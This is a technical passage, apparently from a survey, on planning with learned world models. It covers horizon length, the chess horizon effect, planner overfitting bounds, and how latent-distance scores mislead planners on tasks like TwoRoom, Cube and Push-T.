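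With goals 150 steps away, GEMS raised LeWorldModel's success from 17.8% to 92.8% on Cube and from 4.7% to 68.4% on Push-T. The world model stayed frozen, so its predictions were no more accurate than before, but the planner never used it to predict more than 15 steps ahead. Some of the gain comes from a network in GEMS that suggests promising actions to the search. Zhao and colleagues also tested an earlier method that generates subgoals and suggests actions, and it reached only 68.8% on Cube, so the quality of the subgoals evidently matters a great deal. H-JEPA's published two-task models reached only 26.3% on Cube and 22.9% on Push-T at this distance, even though their training data included the test episodes.

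Stored states help only where the recordings are dense. Two cubes can be arranged in far more ways than one, and the nearest stored state was often badly wrong. In some cases it put one cube about 30 centimetres out of place, while the network's own proposal was within 3 centimetres. GEMS succeeded in 17.7% of the two-cube tasks. For comparison, when the planner was given subgoals from an expert's recording of the same task, always 15 steps ahead, it succeeded in 94.0% of the one-cube tasks but only 35.6% of the two-cube tasks. On the harder task, then, most of the failures remain even when the planner has good subgoals and only a short distance to predict.

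## Choosing how far ahead to plan

Each extra step of prediction adds error, which is a reason to keep the planning horizon short. But a planner that stops early doesn't count what happens later, so it can choose a plan merely because the plan delays a loss past the horizon.

### Stopping too early

Hans Berliner named this problem the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Suppose a program searches three half-moves ahead (its own move, the reply and its next move) and then counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a bishop 3 and a queen 9. Its bishop is trapped, and the opponent can take it at any time.

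If the program makes a quiet move, the opponent takes the bishop and the score is −3. If it instead pushes a pawn to attack the queen, the opponent responds by taking the pawn, since taking the bishop would lose the queen. The program then makes its next move, and the search ends with a score of −1. So the program gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop anyway, for a total of −4.

Replanning doesn't fix this, because the horizon moves forward too. On the next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the program may sacrifice another pawn to hide the loss again. Searching five half-moves ahead would show that one sacrifice only delays the loss, but two in a row would still push it beyond the horizon, and the program would predict losing 2 points of material instead of 3. Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program takes a gain as soon as it can, although waiting would have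 won more.

The usual fix is *quiescence search*. When the program reaches its normal depth, it checks whether the position is quiet. If it isn't, the program keeps searching, but considers only moves that could change the balance sharply, mainly captures, until neither side has one worth making. Either side may decline to capture and accept the current count. In the example, the extended search finds the capture of the bishop, so the pawn sacrifice scores −4 and the program chooses the quiet move, which scores −3. The extension adds little computation because most positions offer few captures. It doesn't help with a loss that comes through quiet moves, such as a distant pawn that nobody can stop from becoming a queen.

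Robot planners have a similar problem, but without such an easy fix. On Push-T, the pusher sometimes has to go around the block before it can push the block the right way, just as the gripper first has to move away from its goal picture. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) cites this as a case where CEM gets stuck. Predicting until everything stops moving would not show that a half-finished detour is worth completing, although it would detect a cup that is tipping over at the last step.

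### Looking too far with too little data

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that planning further ahead can lead to worse decisions, even with unlimited computing time, if the planner estimated its model from limited data. The paper attributes this to overfitting.

Their analysis covers planners that add up discounted rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the horizon to about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The task fixes the discount factor used to judge performance, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the planner can use a smaller one to choose its *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies.

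If the rewards are fixed but the transition probabilities can be anything, the number of policies that could be optimal depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ there is only one (barring ties), the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state. Errors in the transition probabilities can't mislead this planner, since it never uses them. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be optimal and none drops out. This is because, if a policy is optimal in some world at a low $\gamma$, we can give every state in that world an extra chance of staying where it is. Everything then happens more slowly, a higher $\gamma$ exactly offsets the delay, and the same policy is optimal again. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies could be optimal. The more policies that could be optimal, the more likely it is that one of them looks best because of a fluke in the data.

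Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss, meaning the largest shortfall in value from any starting state. If the planner knows the rewards and has $n$ samples of each action in each state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{loss} \le \underbrace{\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}}_{\text{short-sightedness}} + \underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}}_{\text{errors in the model}}$$

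Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at $\gamma$. The first term falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, while the second grows. The table works them out for 10 states, 2 actions, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, with $|\Pi_\gamma|$ set to its maximum of 1,024 throughout. (Only its logarithm matters, so this changes little.)

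| Planning $\gamma$ | Short-sightedness | Model error, $n = 20$ | Model error, $n = 10{,}000$ | Total, $n = 10{,}000$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 99.1 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 98.2 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 117 | 5.2 | 95.2 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 11,669 | 522 | 522 |

The bound is extremely loose. No policy can lose more than 100 here, the value of earning a reward of 1 at every step forever. With 20 samples of every action in every state, the bound guarantees practically nothing at any $\gamma$. With 10,000 samples, the best guarantee is a loss of no more than about 95. The bound does show the shape of the trade-off, but even that is fragile. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) plotted the bound for problems of this size, and an intermediate $\gamma$ was best only over a fairly narrow range of $n$.

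The experiments are much more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action leads to one of five possible next states. For each problem, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 ten-step runs), giving an average of 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. They estimated a model from each dataset, found its best policy for each of a range of discount factors, and evaluated each policy in the true problem with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$.

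The loss fell as $\gamma$ rose from 0, reached a minimum well before $\gamma = 0.99$, and then rose again. The average best $\gamma$ increased with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of only two or three steps. In a related test, the performance the model predicted for the chosen policy kept improving as $\gamma$ rose, even after real performance had started to fall. Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped loss curve.

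Applying these numbers to other tasks would be a mistake. In a random problem, each action can send the system to any of half the states, so its influence fades within a few steps and a short-sighted planner misses little. But in a maze whose only reward is 40 steps away, a planner with $\gamma = 0.6$ would value that reward at about a billionth of its size. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) gives a new bound that accounts for this dependence on the task, using how strongly actions affect the next state and how much the values of different states vary. If actions don't affect the next state at all, planning ahead gains nothing. The paper's results also support shorter horizons when the planner sees only part of the state, as most camera-based planners do.

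The effect also appears when the model is exact but the search is limited. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a tree search that estimates the value of each action from randomly sampled continuations, on a simulated task of collecting rock samples. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled continuations per decision, an intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth grew with the number of samples. A small sample acts as a rough model of the near future, so a deep search can overfit to it too.

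A developer can choose the horizon by cross-validation, as statisticians choose the complexity of a model. Jiang and colleagues split the recorded transitions into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and evaluated the policy in a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn. The $\gamma$ chosen this way came close to the best fixed value at every amount of data, although no single fixed value did well at all of them. One weakness of the method is that a model built from few transitions gives biased evaluations.

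Shortening the horizon is only one way to limit overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues kept the full horizon but had the planner assume that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its future actions would be random, which lowers the estimated value of plans that depend on a precise sequence of events. The loss curve for $\varepsilon$ was almost a mirror image of the curve for $\gamma$, and the best $\varepsilon$ shrank as the data grew. This suggests that shortening the horizon helps mainly by keeping the plan from fitting the model too closely.

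If a planner scores only the end state, lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ doesn't change how it ranks plans of length $H$, because discounting multiplies every plan's utility by the same $\gamma^H$. To shorten its horizon, the planner has to score an earlier state, which requires an estimate of what that intermediate state is worth.

### Estimating what comes after the horizon

A terminal value function supplies this estimate. In the chess example, a function that counted a trapped bishop as lost would score the pawn sacrifice at −4 without deeper search. Sikchi and colleagues analyse the general case for their system, LOOP (Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning). LOOP plans with a learned model and uses a model-free method to learn its value function from stored experience.

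Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's one-step error in total variation distance, $\varepsilon_v$ the largest error in the value function, and $V_{\max}$ the largest value the function can give. Let $\varepsilon_p$ be the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan under its own score. The loss compared with the optimal policy is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_m\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + \gamma^H H\,\varepsilon_m V_{\max} + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\varepsilon_v\right]$$

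The first two terms in the brackets come from model error, and their sum grows with $H$ because model error accumulates over a longer rollout. The last term shrinks because a value attached further in the future counts for less. The factor in front also shrinks, because it accounts for an error of the bracketed size recurring every $H$ steps, and the error recurs less often when $H$ is larger.

The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 100$, $\varepsilon_m = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon_v = 10$. The search is perfect ($\varepsilon_p = 0$) except in the last column, where it falls short by 0.2 for each step in the plan.

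| $H$ | Value error | Model error | Total bound | Total with an imperfect search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 189.2 | 19.8 | 209 | 230 |
| 50 | 30.6 | 19.8 | 50 | 76 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 19.8 | 31 | 63 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 19.8 | 23 | 69 |

Model error contributes the same amount to the bound at every horizon. When $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, as it does here, the model-error term inside the brackets grows with $H$ exactly as fast as the factor in front shrinks, so their product stays at $2\gamma\varepsilon_m R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2 = 19.8$. The total therefore keeps falling as $H$ grows, and this bound alone gives no reason to prefer a middle horizon.

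Sikchi and colleagues present the theorem as a trade-off between model error and value error. They compare planning with a learned model to a planner that looks one step ahead under the true dynamics and relies on the value function for the rest. That planner has no model error, but its bound is $2\gamma\varepsilon_v/(1-\gamma) = 1{,}980$ with these numbers, which is uninformative because the largest possible loss is again 100. Using the learned model for 50 steps adds 19.8 for model error but cuts the value error's contribution to about 31. The theorem gives a good reason to plan with a model when the value function is poor, but is much less help in choosing how many steps to plan.

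The bound is lowest at a middle horizon once some other error grows with $H$. In the last column of the table, the minimum is at around 120 steps because longer plans are harder to search. Prediction error can have the same effect. The theorem assumes the model is equally accurate at every step, but long rollouts drift into states unlike the training data, where $\varepsilon_m$ is likely to be larger.

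If the planner has no value function, $\varepsilon_v$ becomes the largest true value of any state. That is up to 100 in this example, so the numbers in the value-error column can be ten times as large.

### Measured horizons

*HaM-World* (2026) reports how performance changes with the planning horizon on four simulated control tasks. The planner uses CEM to maximise predicted rewards plus a terminal value, carries out the first action, and replans. The researchers trained the system with a horizon of 6 and then changed only the planner's horizon.

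| Task | Return at $H = 6$ | Best $H$ (return) | Return at $H = 20$ | Prediction error after 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole (swinging up a pole) | 58.9 | 12 (63.6) | 61.7 | 7.3 |
| Cheetah (running) | 184.4 | 14 (196.2) | 168.1 | 9.5 |
| Finger (spinning an object) | 254.0 | 6 (254.0) | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | 150.6 | 6 (150.6) | 126.0 | 14.1 |

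The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance fell below the original setting on three of them, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. Going slightly beyond 6 steps improves performance modestly. On Cartpole and Cheetah, the gains are little larger than the variation between the three training runs, and picking the best of several horizons slightly exaggerates them.

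The losses at $H = 20$ are hard to explain. Return falls by only 16% on Reacher, which has the largest prediction error, but by 86% on Finger, where the error is smaller. Error sizes aren't strictly comparable between tasks, so this doesn't rule out prediction error as the cause. But the search also still drew 128 candidates per round even though each contained more than three times as many actions, and the value function was applied to states much further along a rollout. The experiment measures only the combined effect of prediction error and these two changes.

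In another system, success rates levelled off at longer horizons instead of falling. *UniJEPA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 68.4% at $H = 2$, 75.8% at $H = 5$ and 76.0% at $H = 10$. Going from $H = 5$ to $H = 10$ halved the planning speed for a gain of 0.2 points. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a single random seed. The planner also adds up the distance to the goal over every step, so a bad final prediction can affect its score less than it would affect a score based only on the end state. The score itself can also create an apparent limit on the horizon, as one case in the next section shows.

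Any fixed horizon is a compromise if the model is more accurate in some states than in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Chenjun Xiao, Yifan Wu and colleagues let the horizon vary with the state. Their method learns to estimate how much error a rollout will accumulate from each state, and plans further ahead where the estimate is low. It calculates the error over $h$ steps by adding the error of the first step to the estimated error over $h-1$ steps from the next state. For example, a planner that tolerates a total error of 0.1 could look ten steps ahead in an empty corridor, where each step adds an error of 0.01, but only two steps ahead near a door, where each step adds 0.05.

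Xiao and colleagues used these rollouts to train a policy, which learned more efficiently than their model-based and model-free baselines. Applying the idea to an end-state planner requires more care, because the scores of a two-step plan and a ten-step plan are comparable only if the value function accounts for the time and effort still needed. Raw distance from a goal picture doesn't account for either.

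### Scoring one step and executing another

A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead usually executes only the first $K$ of them before it replans, so a developer has to choose both numbers. For example, the planner in *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026), which works on the block-moving task Cube, ranks plans by their predicted final state but executes only the first five actions, so the robot may never reach the state used to choose the plan.

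Scoring only the end state can keep a robot from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a robot is two steps from its goal on an open floor, with $H = 5$ and $K = 1$. Going straight there and staying gives a final distance of 0, but so does waiting for three steps and then going. Because both plans have the same score, the search may return the second. The robot then waits for one step and replans over another five steps, and the same plan again has a perfect score. This can repeat indefinitely, even though every plan would reach the goal. Many planners also start each search from scratch, so the robot isn't committed to finishing an earlier plan. The planner in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* does this to keep model error from accumulating.

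Either of two simple repairs makes the robot set off immediately. The planner can score the state after $K$ steps, the last step it will execute before looking again, or it can use a running cost that adds up the squared distance at every step. With the running cost, waiting totals 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 13, and going at once totals 1.

Both repairs fail if the robot has to move away from the goal first. For example, the robot might be at (0, 0) on a grid and the goal at (2, 0), with a wall between them whose only door is at (1, 3). If the robot stays put, its squared distance to the goal remains 4. The route through the door takes eight steps, and the squared distances after each step are 5, 8, 13, 10, 9, 4, 1 and 0.

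| Score, with $H = 8$ and $K = 1$ | Staying put | Going through the door | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance after 8 steps | 4 | 0 | door |
| Distance after 1 step | 4 | 5 | stay |
| Sum over all 8 steps | 32 | 50 | stay |

Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* reports much the same pattern in planners based on LeWorldModel's design. When the planner executed only part of each plan, scoring the end state at $H$ made usable world models look bad. Scoring at $K$ restored performance on Push-T and on Two-Room, a navigation task. Using running costs substantially restored it across a wider set of standard tasks.

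Vesessook and Yang then tested a deceptive version of Two-Room with a distant door, where moving closer to the goal leads the wrong way. No single distance or value score achieved more than 26.5% success. Giving a local controller a series of waypoints raised success on held-out cases to between 78.8% and 92.7%, so the world model could support a solution that planning with a single score had missed. Retrieving the nearest stored example also did well, so much of the gain may come from having suitable waypoints in the recordings, as with the subgoals in hierarchical planning. They recommend that benchmark results state which step the planner scores and how often it replans. Without this, readers can't tell whether a low success rate reflects the model or the way the planner used it.

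Another option is to keep the scored moment fixed. If the task has a real deadline five steps away, the planner should look five steps ahead, then four, then three. The robot on the open floor may wait at first, but it has to go once two steps remain. A fixed moment also fits the meaning of a terminal utility, which rates the world at a particular time. A horizon that moves forward with every new plan keeps postponing that time.

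Zhao and colleagues combine a countdown with full execution in GEMS. The planner executes all 15 steps of its plan for each subgoal, then chooses a new subgoal based on the time left. When no more than 15 steps remain, it aims directly for the goal. The robot therefore tries to reach every state on which it based a choice before it reconsiders. However, it can't correct its plan for 15 steps if something unexpected happens, and such corrections can matter a great deal, as they did in DINO-WM's maze tasks.

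## How the end state is scored, and what a bad score does

A planner with an accurate world model, a suitable horizon and a thorough search can still choose badly if it scores the predicted end states wrongly. Most planners that work from a goal picture score an end state by its squared distance from the goal in latent space, which gives every number in the latent state the same weight, whether it describes the robot's position or the shade of the floor. This score is good only if states that are close in latent space are also few steps apart in the world, and training does little to ensure that. LeWorldModel, for example, learns to predict the next latent state and to spread its latent states out, but neither objective involves the number of steps between two distant states.

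Straight-line distance to the goal can mislead a planner even when the latent space keeps the states along a route in the right order. Suppose the route follows three quarters of a circle of radius 1. The start is then 1.41 from the goal, but a third of the way along the route the distance has risen to 2. A planner that looks only that far ahead would score staying at the start above following the route. *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models* (2026) analyses how scoring end states by latent distance over a short horizon can reverse the order of candidate plans.

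### Two rooms and one door

The most detailed evidence comes from TwoRoom, a simulated task in which an agent moves between two rooms through a single door. It was the simplest of the four tasks on which Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, but the only one on which both rival world models did better. They found that a linear function of the latent state recovers the agent's position very accurately, so missing information is unlikely to have caused LeWorldModel's weaker result.

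In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Joyjeet Singh looks for the cause using a retrained copy of LeWorldModel. Its planner reached 94% of goals 25 recorded frames ahead, but only 26% of goals 100 frames ahead. A drop like this looks like compounding prediction error, so Singh checked the predictions first. On held-out recordings, the model's error after 25 steps was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. After 75 steps it was still only 19%, and the planner never looks beyond 25. (These rollouts followed recorded actions, so they don't show how well the model predicts the stranger plans that a search can produce.)

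Singh then compared latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions.

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
| --- | --- |
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As the actual distance from the goal increases, latent distance rises, flattens out, and then falls slightly. A state 90 units from the goal gets almost the same score as one 200 units away, and beyond about 120 units, moving away from the goal can improve the score. The failures fit this pattern. The planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended up farther from the goal than it had started.

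Singh doesn't explain why the distance flattens, but the training explains the level at which it flattens. LeWorldModel's second training term pushes each of the 192 numbers towards a variance of 1, and two unrelated states drawn from such a distribution are typically about $\sqrt{2 \times 192} \approx 19.6$ apart. So when two positions are more than about 40 units apart, the planner scores them much as it would score two frames picked at random.

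The latent state still contained the information that the planner needed. Singh fitted a linear function on 350 positions to decode position from it, and the average error on 150 others was only 1.7 units. Singh then replaced the score but kept the same model and search. One new score was the distance between decoded positions. The other came from a small network that Singh trained, without position data, to predict how many steps separate two frames of the same recording.

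| Score | Correlation with true distance | Extra cost when the wall is in between | Distant goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared latent distance | 0.44 | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 0% | 88% |
| Learned number of steps | 0.82 | +24% | 98% |

With the learned score, the planner reached 98% of both near and distant goals, so the apparent limit on its range came from how it scored end states. Extra time doesn't explain the success on distant goals. When Singh cut their time limit from 150 steps to 50, the planner still reached 92% of them with the learned score, compared with 20% with latent distance.

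### Why a worse measure of distance can plan better

The learned score predicts spatial distance less accurately than decoded position does, but a planner needs the length of the route. Suppose the agent is at a wall, the goal is 20 units away on the other side, and the door is 60 units along the wall. The route is 60 units to the door and another 63 to the goal, or 123 in all. A planner that minimizes spatial distance stays at the wall, because the doorway is 63 units from the goal and the agent's current position is only 20. If it minimizes route length instead, it heads for the door, because getting there reduces the remaining distance from 123 units to 63.

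The network can learn this because the recorded agents had to walk through the door. Singh measured the effect by comparing pairs of positions that were equally far apart. At distances of 60 to 80 units, the network predicted an average of 45 steps if both positions were in the same room and 56 if the wall was between them. Decoded position does nearly as well, probably because most of the arena is open floor and a 25-step plan can often get through the door.

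The measurements support this explanation, but the two new scores differ in success by only five goals out of 50. Both were tested on the same episodes, and even if the failures overlap in the most favourable way, an exact test gives p = 0.06.

### How little of the distance is position

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, reached a similar diagnosis by taking the distance apart. They used three copies of LeWorldModel from different training runs. A linear function that decodes the agent's two coordinates depends on only two directions in the 192-dimensional latent space. With $P$ as the projection onto those directions, the score splits into two parts:

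$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_g\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert P(\hat z_H - z_g)\rVert^2}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\lVert (I-P)(\hat z_H - z_g)\rVert^2}_{\text{everything else}}$$

Position made up only 0.5–0.7% of the total squared distance. If the total is 400, position contributes between 2 and 3, so a 1% change in everything else, about 4, changes the total more than getting the position exactly right.

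The team then planned with each part separately on 40 test cases, with a limit of 50 actions. The last two rows of the table use a learned score, which the next section describes.

| Score | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Full latent distance | 1.7% |
| Position part only | 90.8% |
| Everything else | 1.7% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 94.2% |
| Learned from frames up to 50 steps apart | 36.7% |
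| Learned from frames any distance apart in an episode | 97.5% |

Discarding more than 99% of the score made the planner work. More search didn't help on the one copy where the team tried it. Success stayed at 2.5% when they raised the search from 300 samples and 10 rounds to 1,000 samples and 20 rounds.

They also drew 300 random plans per episode, ranked them by each score, and compared the rankings with the length of the route that would remain after each plan. The rank correlation with remaining route length was 0.02 for latent distance, which is almost no relationship, and 0.86 for decoded position.

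Rescaling the 192 numbers helped little. On a separate set of 100 cases, latent distance succeeded 7.0% of the time. Dividing each number by its typical spread lowered this to 3.3%, while fitting a weight for each number using the true route lengths raised it to 21.3%. Separate weights can't isolate position because it is encoded in combinations of many numbers.

### Learning how many steps remain

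Li and colleagues propose a *trajectory reachability model*, a small network that scores a predicted end state against the goal. They train it on pairs of frames from the same recording, at times $t_i$ and $t_j$, to predict the gap $\lvert t_i - t_j\rvert$ from the frames' latent states. The encoder and predictor stay frozen, and the planner uses the predicted gap in place of latent distance.

On the 100-case set, this raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 7.0% to 96.7%. The training data for the score excluded every recording that supplied a start or goal. The same method raised the success rate of PLDM, another world model that learns from pixels, from 32.7% to 84.0%.

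The score depends on the training pairs. When the team shuffled the time labels among them, success fell to 0%, so adding a network doesn't help by itself. Limiting the pairs to at most 50 steps apart, without changing their number, cut success on the 40-case set from 97.5% to 36.7%, because the planner has to compare states much farther from the goal than that. The recordings also have to cover the door. In a test on one copy of the model, success rose from 7% to 60% when the team increased the share of pairs that included a frame near the door while keeping the total the same.

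The number of steps between two states in a recording is an imperfect measure of their distance, since the recorded agent may have wandered. In TwoRoom, step count and distance still had a rank correlation of 0.88. The step-count label is also the same in both directions, which suits walking between rooms but not knocking a cup off a table. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) instead uses a directed measure of time. It finds that a learned time cost helps most when the layout determines progress. In tasks with a lot of contact, using the time information to train the model and then planning with ordinary latent distance worked better.

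*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also replaces latent distance on TwoRoom, using a learned value function instead. With this function and goals 25 steps away, most of the planners tested succeeded almost every time, even though their search methods and computing budgets were very different. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) learns a cost from the order of frames in recordings, and finds that it also matters which predicted states are scored. Giving more weight to the last few states allows the planner to take actions that don't bring immediate progress.

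Li and colleagues' success rates are not comparable with Singh's. Singh ran 50 episodes with goals 100 frames ahead and a limit of 150 steps, while Li and colleagues chose goals by distance and set a limit of 50 steps in both of their test sets. The copies of the model also differed. This is why the same latent-distance score has baselines of 26%, 1.7% and 7.0%, and why the rates are mainly useful for comparisons within one test set. The two diagnoses are separate measurements, although Singh credits an earlier paper by Li and two co-authors with the general argument that latent distance is a poor guide to reachability.

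### Accurate predictors that plan badly

A bad score may also explain an odd result from Singh's earlier paper, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026). The paper compares three versions of LeWorldModel on the same episodes. The table gives one-step error relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves. The last column, from the later paper, shows how well latent distance ranks pairs of positions by true distance.

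| Version | One-step error | Goals 25 frames ahead | Goals 100 frames ahead | Rank correlation of latent and true distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh's earlier | 0.83 | 78% | 80% | 0.87 |
| Original authors' | 0.41 | 84% | 14% | 0.42 |
| Singh's corrected | 0.12 | 94% | 26% | 0.45 |

Better prediction goes with better planning for nearby goals, but for distant goals the least accurate model is by far the best planner. With a limit of 50 steps, the other two finish farther from the goal on average than an agent taking random actions. The most accurate model still beats the middle one, so the order isn't fully reversed. Ranking the models by the quality of their latent distance gives exactly this planning order, and the match holds when a fourth version is included, which has a correlation of 0.85 and 66% success.

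Singh suggests one reason why a model might predict well but measure distance poorly. The corrected model spreads its latent states over about 68 dimensions, compared with 19 for the fourth version, without making position easier to decode. The extra dimensions could outweigh position in the summed distance. But the versions also differ in how they process images and actions, and each comes from a single training run, so this remains a correlation across four models.

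A model's accuracy does seem to matter once the score is sound. When Singh planned with decoded positions, the corrected model reached 88% of distant goals, compared with 70% for the less accurate original. Choosing a model by its one-step error is therefore risky mainly when nobody has checked the score the planner will use.

### Changing the latent space instead

Another approach is to keep latent distance as the score and train the model so that it means more. In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026) add a penalty for curved paths to LeWorldModel's training. If $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ is the change in the latent state over one step, the penalty is

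$$1 - \cos(v_t, v_{t+1})$$

which is zero when consecutive changes point in the same direction. On a straight path, the distance to the goal falls at every step, unlike in the circle example. The success rates below are averages over three training runs.

| Task | No penalty | Best weight tested | Largest weight tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom | 90.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Cube | 76.7% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
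| Reacher | 82.3% | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| Push-T | 94.7% | 95.3% | 20.7% |

The penalty generally makes the predicted end states of different plans more alike. A moderate penalty can help, because the differences that remain lie more along the direction to the goal. On Push-T, a strong penalty shrinks even those differences, so good plans become hard to tell from bad ones.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how well the score identifies good plans. They executed 300 candidate plans in the simulator and compared the 30 that the planner scored best with the 30 that finished closest to the goal. Their *elite regret* is the difference in average final distance between the two groups, divided by the range of distances among all 300. They then removed the nonlinear part of the predictor's response to actions from frozen models. Average regret rose and success fell in all nine combinations of task and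 penalty weight.

Smaller changes had less consistent effects. In Reacher, halving the nonlinear response raised regret but also raised success in the models trained without the penalty. Elite regret measures only the first round of the search, and a planner can recover in later rounds or by replanning. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) defines regret differently, as the difference between the chosen plan's probability of reaching the goal and the best plan's.

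Making distances more meaningful can mean losing information. In *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) require a minimum amount of variation along random directions in the latent space. This gives smooth paths and distances that track progress in navigation and reaching, but it can make other details that a task needs harder to recover. For example, a latent state containing only the gripper's position would give excellent distances for reaching but would be useless for checking whether the gripper holds a cup.

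### Where the repairs fail

Singh's learned score did much worse on the weights that Maes and colleagues released. Scoring by decoded position raised success on distant goals from 14% to 70%, but scoring by the learned number of steps raised it only to 34%. Singh attributes this to the network being trained on real frames but applied to predicted states during planning. On Singh's corrected model, the network's average error rises only from 12.5 steps on real frames to 12.9 on predicted ones. On the released weights, it rises from 10.4 to 18.0. A nonlinear network can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs, while a linear function tends to get worse gradually.

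This can't be the whole explanation. The 34% was measured after Singh retrained the network on predicted states as well, which cut its error on them to 8.2 steps. That is smaller than the 12.9-step error on the other model, where the success rate was 98%. Both error figures come from rollouts of recorded actions, so they may miss errors on the states that the search reaches.

The learned score of Li and colleagues also sometimes fails. They tried it on seven more versions of LeWorldModel, using easier goals that planning with latent distance already reached at least 82% of the time. Success rates rose slightly for four versions and stayed the same for two, but fell from 90% to 60% for the seventh, an early snapshot from training. They also tested a related score, trained on true route lengths, in altered versions of TwoRoom. Planning with this score reached 70% and 44% of goals in two layouts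 with the door moved, and none when they rotated the wall.

The gains are also much smaller outside navigation. Success on Cube rose only from 6.7% to 11.0%. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, Li and colleagues combined latent distance with a score trained on the objects' true positions and angles. The combined score ranked plans much better, raising the rank correlation from 0.49 to 0.82, but success rose only from 40.0% to 52.7%. Parallel prediction had also greatly reduced prediction error on Push-T but barely changed success. Contact is hard to execute, and with goals 75 steps away, few of the sampled plans would have succeeded, however they were scored.

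Even within TwoRoom, some effects depend on the copy of the model. Singh committed in advance to comparing 110 pairs of episodes with equally distant goals, one in the same room and one across the wall. With latent distance as the score, the earlier model reached 79% of same-room goals and 40% of goals across the wall. After Singh corrected the scale of the actions, it reached 75% and 62%. The corrected model reached only 15% and 21%, with no significant difference between the two. Since that planner did badly on both kinds of goal, its main problem was distance rather than the wall.

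### Using the training objective as the score

All these repairs add a score or adjust the latent space so that an existing one works better. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, propose using the model's own training objective as the score. Their model, S-JEPA, learns by removing noise. During training, the researchers add random noise to the latent state of a real future frame. The network receives the noisy version, the current situation $c$ and the actions $a$, and has to restore the original. To score a plan, they put the goal $g$ in place of the real future:

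$$E(a \mid g) = \sum_{\tau} \lambda_\tau\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert f(g_\tau, \tau \mid c, a) - g\rVert^2, \qquad g_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,g + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\tau$ is the noise level and $\lambda_\tau$ is its weight. The value of $\bar\alpha_\tau$ runs from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). If the actions make the goal a likely outcome, the network restores the goal well and the score is low. With suitable weights over all noise levels, the score is an upper bound on $-\log p(g \mid c, a)$, up to a constant, so minimising the score favours plans that make the goal more probable.

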